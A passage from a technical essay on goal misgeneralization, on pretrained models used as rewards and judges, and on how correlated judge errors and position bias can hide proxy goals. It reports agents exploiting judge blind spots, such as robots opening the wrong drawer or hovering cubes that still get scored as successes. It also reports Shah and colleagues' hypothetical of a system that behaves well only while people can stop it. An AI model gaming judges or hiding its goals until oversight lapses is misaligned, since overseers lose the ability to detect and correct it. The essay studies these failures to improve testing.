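These policies achieved 95 per cent of the performance of ordinary policies at moving a point to a target, 66 per cent at balancing a pole and 70 per cent at driving a simulated car round a track. The approach works less well in more complex situations. When the point moved in six dimensions instead of one, the policy's score fell from 99 to 57 per cent of the best possible. The approach also needs a dense reward, because a reward that arrives only at the end gives the agent no guidance along the way.

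Since the policies never saw the scene, changing its appearance made little or no difference. The driving policy was trained on a flat track seen from above. Without further training, it drove in a three-dimensional version of the track and steered a simulated mobile robot along corridors in scans of real buildings. An ordinary image-based policy would usually need retraining.

In these tests the reward came from an exact formula, but Byrd and colleagues also showed that the policy could use an estimate. For the pole task, they trained two networks on 100,000 samples each, one to estimate the reward from images and the other to estimate the full state (the exact positions and speeds). The reward-based policy scored 736 with estimated rewards, compared with 836 with true ones. A policy that relied on the estimated state scored 189, about the same as acting at random. A vision-language model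 might supply the single number that the reward-based policy needs, though the researchers did not try one.

The tests changed how the task looked but not the task itself, so they do not show that observing the reward prevents goal misgeneralization. If the target had always been to the right during training, a policy that ignored the reward and always moved right would have done at least as well as one that used it, without needing trial moves. That policy would then fail when the target was on the left, even though its reward fell at every step.

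The sphere-visiting agent probably learned to ignore its rewards because its partner was right whenever it was present in training, so past reward gave the agent little information that it couldn't get from the partner. Shah and colleagues report that the agent's developers suggested training it with a wider range of partners so that it would learn to copy selectively. An agent learns to respond to lower-than-expected reward only if its training includes situations in which its usual approach earns less than expected. Observing the reward can make later correction faster, but the designer still has to vary the training situations.

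Using a judge's score as an input also directly exposes the policy to the judge's errors. In ordinary training, many episodes contribute to each change, so random errors partly cancel out. A policy that responds to the latest scores could make a mistake because of a single bad score.

### Mistakes made before the correction

An agent with the wrong goal can do damage before further training corrects it, even if the reward is accurate. Shah and colleagues studied this in a grid world where the agent earns reward by chopping down trees. Trees grow back faster when more of them are standing, so the best policy is to leave them alone when they are scarce. The agent learned continuously in a world that never reset, with no separation between training and deployment.

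At first the agent was so bad at chopping trees that getting better always increased its reward, so the goals "chop sustainably" and "chop as fast as possible" led to the same improvements. Once it became competent, it cut down all the trees in most copies of the world and then got almost no reward for a long time. It later learned to leave the last few trees alone, and finally to chop only when about seven or more were standing.

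The reward was correct throughout, and more training did correct the goal, but only after the agent had destroyed the trees. The correction was possible only because new trees kept appearing, though very slowly. When the minimum growth rate was set to zero, the agent still destroyed every tree and could never recover. A pretrained judge that scored sustainability from an image might have lowered the reward while a few trees remained. That would help only if someone had thought to ask about sustainability, and they might then also have trained the agent for it beforehand.

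Whether more training is practical after deployment also depends on how much harm the agent's failures do while it explores. An agent that needs 50 episodes on average to find the right target fails 49 times first. Those failures hardly matter in a simulator, and they may be tolerable for a robot folding towels if a person resets the scene. But a single failure could be unacceptable for an agent that sends payments or drives on public roads.

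One way to limit the damage is to make the agent cautious where its goal is uncertain. Shah and colleagues suggest keeping several models that all fit the training data and deferring to a person when the models disagree. They warn that requiring unanimity could make the agent too cautious to be useful. The agent must also recognize its uncertainty in time, but the CoinRun agents studied by Trinh and colleagues asked for help only after making mistakes. Abdel Sadek and colleagues propose that future methods treat the true goal as uncertain in rare situations and reward safe behaviour there.

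Shah and colleagues also describe a hypothetical case that learning after deployment would not correct in time. A capable system might have an undesired goal and know that people would shut it down if it acted on that goal. It would then behave exactly as intended for as long as anyone could intervene. Even an accurate judge of its behaviour would give it full reward, so training would have nothing to correct. People would first see evidence of the wrong goal when the system no longer expected anyone to be able to stop it.

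## How can one test for a wrong goal when the judge is also a pretrained model?

Designers can correct a wrong goal only if they notice it. In CoinRun a wrong goal is easy to notice, because designers can move the coin and use the game's own rule to count how often the agent reaches it. But designers often use a reward from a pretrained model because nobody could write such a rule, so they may also need a second pretrained model to judge the test. If that model makes the same mistakes as the first, an agent with the wrong goal will pass.

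### Scoring a failure with the training reward

Richard Ngo's *Outer vs inner misalignment* (2022) describes a simple way to look for the cause when an agent fails in a new situation, which is to score the failed episode with the reward function that trained the agent. If the agent acted competently, a high score means the reward favours the unwanted behaviour (outer misspecification), and a low score means the agent has misgeneralized its goal. If the agent acted incompetently, it has a capability problem, whatever the score.

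The test works well in the 64-tile level, where the reward is a formula that applies equally to every level. But a learned reward can itself generalize wrongly. *Failure Modes of Learning Reward Models for LLMs and other Sequence Models*, a preliminary survey, lists "reward misgeneralization" as one of three broad ways that reward models fail.

Suppose a vision-language model learned to score CoinRun from videos in which the coin was always at the far right, and every score it gave during the agent's training was correct. The designer then moves the coin to tile 20, the agent runs past it to the end, and the model gives the run a full score. The test points to outer misspecification, but by the swapping argument, a perfect judge would have given the same scores in training and produced the same agent.

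A low score can also mislead, because a judge might give a run a low score just because the scene looks strange. CLIP, for example, gave erratic rewards for a hill drawn without textures. The designer therefore also needs to know whether the rewards were right during training.

| Rewards in training | Score for the new failure | Likely fault | What to change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Low | The policy learned a proxy | The training situations |
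| Right | High | The policy learned a proxy, and the reward model is also wrong in the new situation | The training situations, after correcting the reward model for them |
| Wrong | High | The reward probably taught the failure | The reward |
| Wrong | Low | Unclear | Compare with an agent trained on an exact reward |

### Whether the two failures can be separated

Ngo objects that this way of sorting failures requires someone to evaluate the training reward in the new situation. That makes sense if the situation resembles training or the reward is very general. But after a large change, such as a move from simulation to the real world, even human evaluators may have several reasonable ways to extend the reward.

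Suppose a new level contains a banknote instead of a coin, and the agent runs past it to the end. One designer might extend "get the coin" to "get the money", so the run scores 0 and the agent has misgeneralized its goal. Another might extend it to "finish the level", so the run scores 10. If people wanted the money, the second reward seems to be at fault, even though the agent and its training are the same in both cases.

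Ngo instead asks what caused the behaviour. The agent doesn't learn during the test, so its test score cannot be a cause. The causes are the rewards it received in training and the inductive biases that shaped how it generalized from them. One could ask how much the training rewards would have to change to prevent the failure. Ngo considers this way of classifying failures rough, because both causes contribute to every action.

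People can also disagree about whether a training reward was "right". CoinRun's reward was right if it only had to reward getting the coin. If it also had to withhold reward from an agent that got the coin for the wrong reason, it was wrong, as is any reward that depends only on behaviour. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* shows that feedback on behaviour cannot guarantee an honest agent, even when every judgment in training is correct.

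These objections are good reasons not to force every failure into one of two categories. The distinction is still useful, because the designer has to decide whether to change the reward or the training situations. The designer can often settle this by training again with an exact reward, keeping everything else the same, and seeing whether the failure disappears.

*CriticHack* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) ran this comparison with a simulated robot that had to open the middle drawer of a cabinet. Before fine-tuning, the robot's policy opened the middle drawer in 17.2 per cent of attempts and the upper drawer in 14.1 per cent. The researchers then fine-tuned copies of the policy on different rewards. One came from Robometer, a general-purpose reward model that scores camera images against an instruction, and another was the simulator's own signal that the task was complete.

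| Reward used for fine-tuning | Change in success | Change in wrong-drawer failures |
|---|---|---|
| Robometer | +10.2 points | +10.9 points |
| Simulator's completion signal | +13.9 points | +1.6 points |

Only the reward differed, so Robometer's scores caused the increase in wrong-drawer failures, making the increase a case of outer misspecification. In CoinRun, the same comparison would show no difference between an exact reward and an accurate judge.

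The effect also appeared on a physical robot. After training in simulation, the Robometer policies opened the wrong drawer in 24.2 per cent of 120 trials, compared with 10.0 per cent for policies trained on the completion signal.

### When the judge shares the reward's bias

A designer without an exact reward might miss such a failure entirely. Suppose an agent runs 200 test episodes in changed situations, pursuing the proxy in 150 and achieving the intended goal in 50. Two judges score the episodes, and both pass every true success. The first judge shares the training reward's bias and also passes 90 per cent of the proxy episodes, while the second passes only 20 per cent.

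| Measured by | Proxy episodes passed, out of 150 | True successes passed, out of 50 | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| The environment's state | 0 | 50 | 25% |
| Judge with the training reward's bias | 135 | 50 | 92.5% |
| Second judge | 30 | 50 | 40% |

The first judge's report of 92.5 per cent success looks like strong evidence that the agent learned the intended goal. The second judge's report of 40 per cent is also wrong, but the gap gives the designer a reason to look at the episodes. If the second judge had passed 80 per cent of the proxy episodes, it would have reported 85 per cent success, and the designer might have ignored the small difference.

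If the designer knows how often a judge errs, the true success rate can be calculated. Let m be the measured success rate, t the share of true successes that the judge passes, and f the share of failures that it passes. The true rate s is

s = (m − f) / (t − f)

For the first judge, this gives (0.925 − 0.9) / (1 − 0.9) = 0.25, which is correct. But if the designer estimated f as 0.88 instead of 0.90, the answer would be 0.375, and if they estimated it as 0.92, the answer would be 0.06. With the second judge, the same errors in f would give answers between 0.23 and 0.27. So a very biased judge is hard to correct even when the designer knows about the bias.

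The value of f must also come from the changed situations. If the first judge passed only 5 per cent of failures in the training situations and the designer used that figure instead, the formula would give a success rate of 92 per cent.

Real judges can be this biased. Robometer's published training recipe ends an episode once the model's estimated probability of success exceeds 0.6. Luo and colleagues found that this test accepted 89 per cent of wrong-drawer failures in one set of episodes, but only 73 per cent of successes. If a judge with those rates scored the 200 episodes, the measured success rate would be 85 per cent.

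Robometer's overall accuracy did not reveal the problem. On the initial policy's episodes, it scored a random success above a random failure with a probability of 0.85. When the failure was a wrong drawer, the probability was only 0.54, barely better than guessing. It was 0.91 for the other failures, most of which were easy to recognize because the robot had made little progress. Wrong-drawer episodes were about 17 per cent of the failures, so the overall figure was 0.17 × 0.54 + 0.83 × 0.91 = 0.85.

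Luo and colleagues also propose a check that a designer can make before training. Training makes an outcome more common if it scores higher on average than the episodes it can replace. Opening the wrong drawer scored far above doing nothing useful, so it became more common even though correct openings scored at least as well on average. In a second task, where the robot had to stack one of two cubes, the researchers used this rule to predict which of three arrangements would make wrong-cube stacks more common. After training, these stacks rose from 20 to 69 per cent in that arrangement and did not increase in the other two.

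This check compares kinds of outcome, so someone still has to identify the wrong-object episodes in the initial policy's behaviour. It also covers only outcomes that the initial policy produces, and would miss a proxy that appears only in changed situations.

A judge's errors can also change as the agent improves. In *When Better Policies Leave Harder Failures*, Guan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated robot to put a cube in a tray. The simulator alone determined which attempts the robot learned from, while a vision-language model judged attempts separately. The robot's success rate was 97.0 per cent during training and 66.8 per cent without it. The judge accepted 50.0 per cent of the trained robot's "hover" failures, in which the arm still held the cube above the tray floor, and 31.1 per cent of the untrained robot's.

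The judge had not changed. More of the remaining hovers were below the tray's rim, where the rim could hide the gap under the cube from a low camera. In a separate test, the judge accepted 148 of 160 hovers below the rim and none of 160 above it.

Guan and colleagues also report that accepted hovers fell from 5.0 to 0.9 per cent of all attempts, because the robot failed much less often. Part of the shift came from the way they refitted the robot's controller, not from the robot learning to succeed. Still, the result shows that a judge's error rate on an early policy may not hold for a later one. It also suggests that a second judge may need a second camera, because a different model given the same picture would lack the same evidence.

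### How often judges make the same mistakes

A second judge is useful only if it makes different mistakes from the first, and language models often make the same ones. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time, compared with the 33 per cent expected from random guessing among the wrong answers. More accurate models shared more errors, even when they had different designs and came from different companies. When one model graded others against its own answers, it overstated the accuracy of weaker models, especially those from the same company.

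Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured the overlap between models acting as judges. Their ten judges were five small open models, each with two kinds of prompt, and they chose the better of two written answers. The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.21, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means identical errors. If n judges have an average correlation of ρ, their votes carry about as much statistical information as this many independent judges:

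n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

For the ten judges, this is 10 / (1 + 9 × 0.206) = 3.5. The figure describes how uncertain the average of their votes is, but does not predict how often the majority will be right.

Stronger judges were more accurate, but their errors were more alike. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 come from three companies and were each right on 91 to 93 per cent of the pairs in one dataset. Their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so the three were equivalent to about 1.4 independent judges. All three were wrong on the same pair 7.7 times as often as they would have been if their errors were independent. Errors were about as correlated between judges from different companies as between judges from the same company.

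The errors of the strongest judges had a correlation of only 0.07 with those of small open models. Adding five small models to six strong ones roughly doubled the effective number of judges, from 1.9 to 3.8. However, the mixed group's majority was right on 91.5 per cent of pairs, compared with 93.3 per cent for the majority of the three strongest. A weaker judge could still be worth including to detect a shared bias, since its disagreement in the right places can reveal the bias even if the others outvote it.

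Changing the type of judge may not be enough either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with specialized decision models as graders and found correlated errors across both types and across vendors. The study could not determine whether the cause was similar training, an overly literal reading of the grading rules, or disagreement among the human raters. If rater disagreement was the cause, some of the shared errors may be faults in the labels.

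High agreement between judges can hide mediocre accuracy. In *BAITBENCH* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 judged whether AI agents had exploited shortcuts in machine-learning tasks. They agreed on 93.6 per cent of runs, but each matched a human label in only 19 of 25 cases. In the 23 labelled cases where the judges agreed, their verdict matched the human label in 18. *BAITBENCH* describes the labelled cases as an audit targeted at disagreements, so these comparisons with human labels don't estimate the judges' overall accuracy.

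All these studies used text. *FailBench* (Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan, 2026) tested how well 13 vision-language models could tell success from failure in 2,197 recorded robot attempts from 14 sources. The best model, Gemini 3 Flash, had a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on successes and on failures) of 0.77, where guessing would give 0.5. No model exceeded 0.60 on assembly tasks that depended on physical contact.

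Navasardyan and colleagues conclude that the models mostly fail on different attempts. In an average pair, both models were wrong on only 28 per cent of the attempts that at least one got wrong. Models this inaccurate would share many errors by chance, but the figure for the two best models was 27 per cent, about twice the 14 per cent that independent errors at their accuracy would give. A majority vote of the three best models scored 0.78, compared with 0.76 for the best model alone and about 0.83 expected from three independent judges with similar scores.

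The models also tended to report success when the evidence was unclear, which is the error that most helps an agent with a proxy goal. In an example from Lee and colleagues, Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 gave full marks to a robot that was still holding a toy monkey above the towel it was supposed to put it on. *VLAW* (2026), a system for training robot policies, had a similar problem with yes-or-no verdicts. Counting a success only when the model gave "yes" a probability above 0.8 greatly reduced false successes, but a stricter threshold won't catch those the judge is confident about.

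### Errors that depend on the order

Some researchers compare agents by showing a judge one episode from each and asking which is better. The judge's answer can depend on which episode comes first, as it did for GPT-4 in the maze experiment and for the larger model that Müller and Kudenko tested.

*LCES* (2025), a study of essay grading, measured how often a model changed its preference when researchers reversed the order of two essays. Mistral-7B changed its preference for 51.4 per cent of pairs in one collection. A judge that chose at random would change it half the time, and one that always chose the first essay would change it every time. But Mistral-7B's final grades agreed moderately with human grades, so it probably judged some pairs by content and others by position. Larger models such as GPT-4o were more consistent.

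*Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey, reports that position bias is strongest when the two candidates are close in quality. That is a problem for testing goals, because an agent with a proxy goal often looks as skilful as one with the intended goal. Suppose an old agent and a new one both run past the coin, so neither is better, and the judge picks the second episode 80 per cent of the time when it can't tell them apart. If the designer always shows the new agent second, it will win about 80 of 100 comparisons. If each agent is shown second in half the comparisons, the new agent will win about 50.

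Asking the judge about each pair in both orders removes this bias from the average, but a pair on which the judge changes its answer gives no evidence of which agent is better. The designer should therefore report how many such pairs there were. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) found that extreme changes were less common when judges gave a verdict without first writing out their reasoning.

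Scoring one episode at a time does not entirely avoid the problem. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) found that the order of the score options and of the rubric criteria also affected the result.

### What a sound test would include

In the hypothetical mug task from earlier, the coffee machine is always on the left in training. The test needs scenes with the machine on the right to distinguish the goal "under the machine" from "to the left". Randomly varying the mug's position or the lighting would not distinguish them, because both goals would still lead to the same movement.

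The simulator should determine success from the positions of the objects and record the proxy outcome as well. In the drawer task, Luo and colleagues counted a success when the middle drawer was open at least 54 millimetres, and they separately counted every episode in which the robot opened the upper drawer more than 20 millimetres further. Without the second count, a robot that opened both drawers would have counted simply as a success. A programmed check can also be wrong, like the one that accepted a hallucinated Oracle in NetHack, so somebody should watch some of the episodes that pass.

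A real kitchen may have no such record of positions. The designer then needs a judge that had no part in training, from a different model family and preferably with a different camera view. Hossain and colleagues' results suggest that choosing a model from a different company is weak evidence of independence. The designer can measure independence by having people label some of the test episodes and checking whether the judge and the training reward make mistakes on the same episodes.

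The labelled sample should include randomly chosen episodes as well as those on which the judges disagree. In the 200-episode example, suppose the first judge also passed all 30 proxy episodes that the second judge passed. A person who checked only the 105 episodes on which the judges disagreed would find that all of them were failures, but would miss another 30 failures among the 80 episodes that both judges passed.

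A fairly small random sample would expose a gap as large as the one in the example. If people labelled 40 of the 200 episodes, they would usually find between 5 and 15 successes, rather than the 37 implied by the first judge's rate. Estimating the success rate precisely, or detecting a rare proxy, would take many more labels.

A judge improved with one set of labels needs to be tested on another. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) reports on a judge whose prompt was adjusted until it matched human labels 80 per cent of the time on a small subset of the data. On the full set, it matched them 51.9 per cent of the time. Both this judge and the GPT-4 judge that judged 77 per cent of maze paths correctly would be poor substitutes for measuring the state. In the test of maths reasoning, a number check and a language-model judge gave very different rates for the same models, so a result can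 depend heavily on the measure.

Last, the test must check that the agent could have achieved the intended goal. Shah and colleagues made this ability part of their definition of goal misgeneralization. They also wanted each example to include a non-trivial task that the model performed almost perfectly in the new setting. For the mug robot, that task would be pushing the mug to the left.

The designer could check whether the robot can also push the mug to the right by briefly training a copy with the machine on that side and seeing whether it learns much faster than a new robot would. Removing the familiar object, as Fang and colleagues did, takes less work.

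### How far published studies go

Several studies meet most of these requirements, but the ones that do so most fully did not use a pretrained reward.

| Study | Source of training signal | Situations built to separate the goals | How researchers measured success | Check of capability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Langosco and colleagues, CoinRun | Game's reward | Yes, moved coins | Game's rule | Partial, since agents still got past obstacles |
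| Abdel Sadek and colleagues | Game's reward | Yes, rare kinds of maze | Game's rule | Partial, since agents did well in ordinary mazes |
| Fang and colleagues | Demonstrations | Yes, new instructions in old scenes | Simulator | Yes, removal of the familiar object |
| Baumli and colleagues | CLIP | No, only held-out goals | Simulator | None for separating goals |
| Nait El Barj and Sautory | GPT-4's preferences | Yes, cheese anywhere | Game's score | No separate check |
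| SIMA 2's practice in ASKA | Gemini's scores | No | The same Gemini reward model, plus a separate hand-run test | No separate check |
| Luo and colleagues | Robometer and other rewards | No, the wrong drawer was also there in training | Simulator | Partial, through policies trained on the completion signal |

Nait El Barj and Sautory came closest to testing whether a pretrained reward changes the learned goal. They measured success without relying on GPT-4, but had neither an invisible-cheese baseline nor a capability check. The drawer study has the best control for the reward and trained several policies per reward. However, it tested them on the task they were trained on, so a policy that had learned a proxy the reward never penalized would have looked fine.

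A small change to the drawer task could provide the missing test. The instruction always named the middle drawer, so a policy could earn full reward while ignoring the instruction. A researcher could ask the policies trained on Robometer and those trained on the simulator's signal to open the upper drawer, and record which drawer each policy opens. The simulator already measures both drawers, so the test would not need a judge. Briefly training policies on the new instruction would show whether the robot can follow it.
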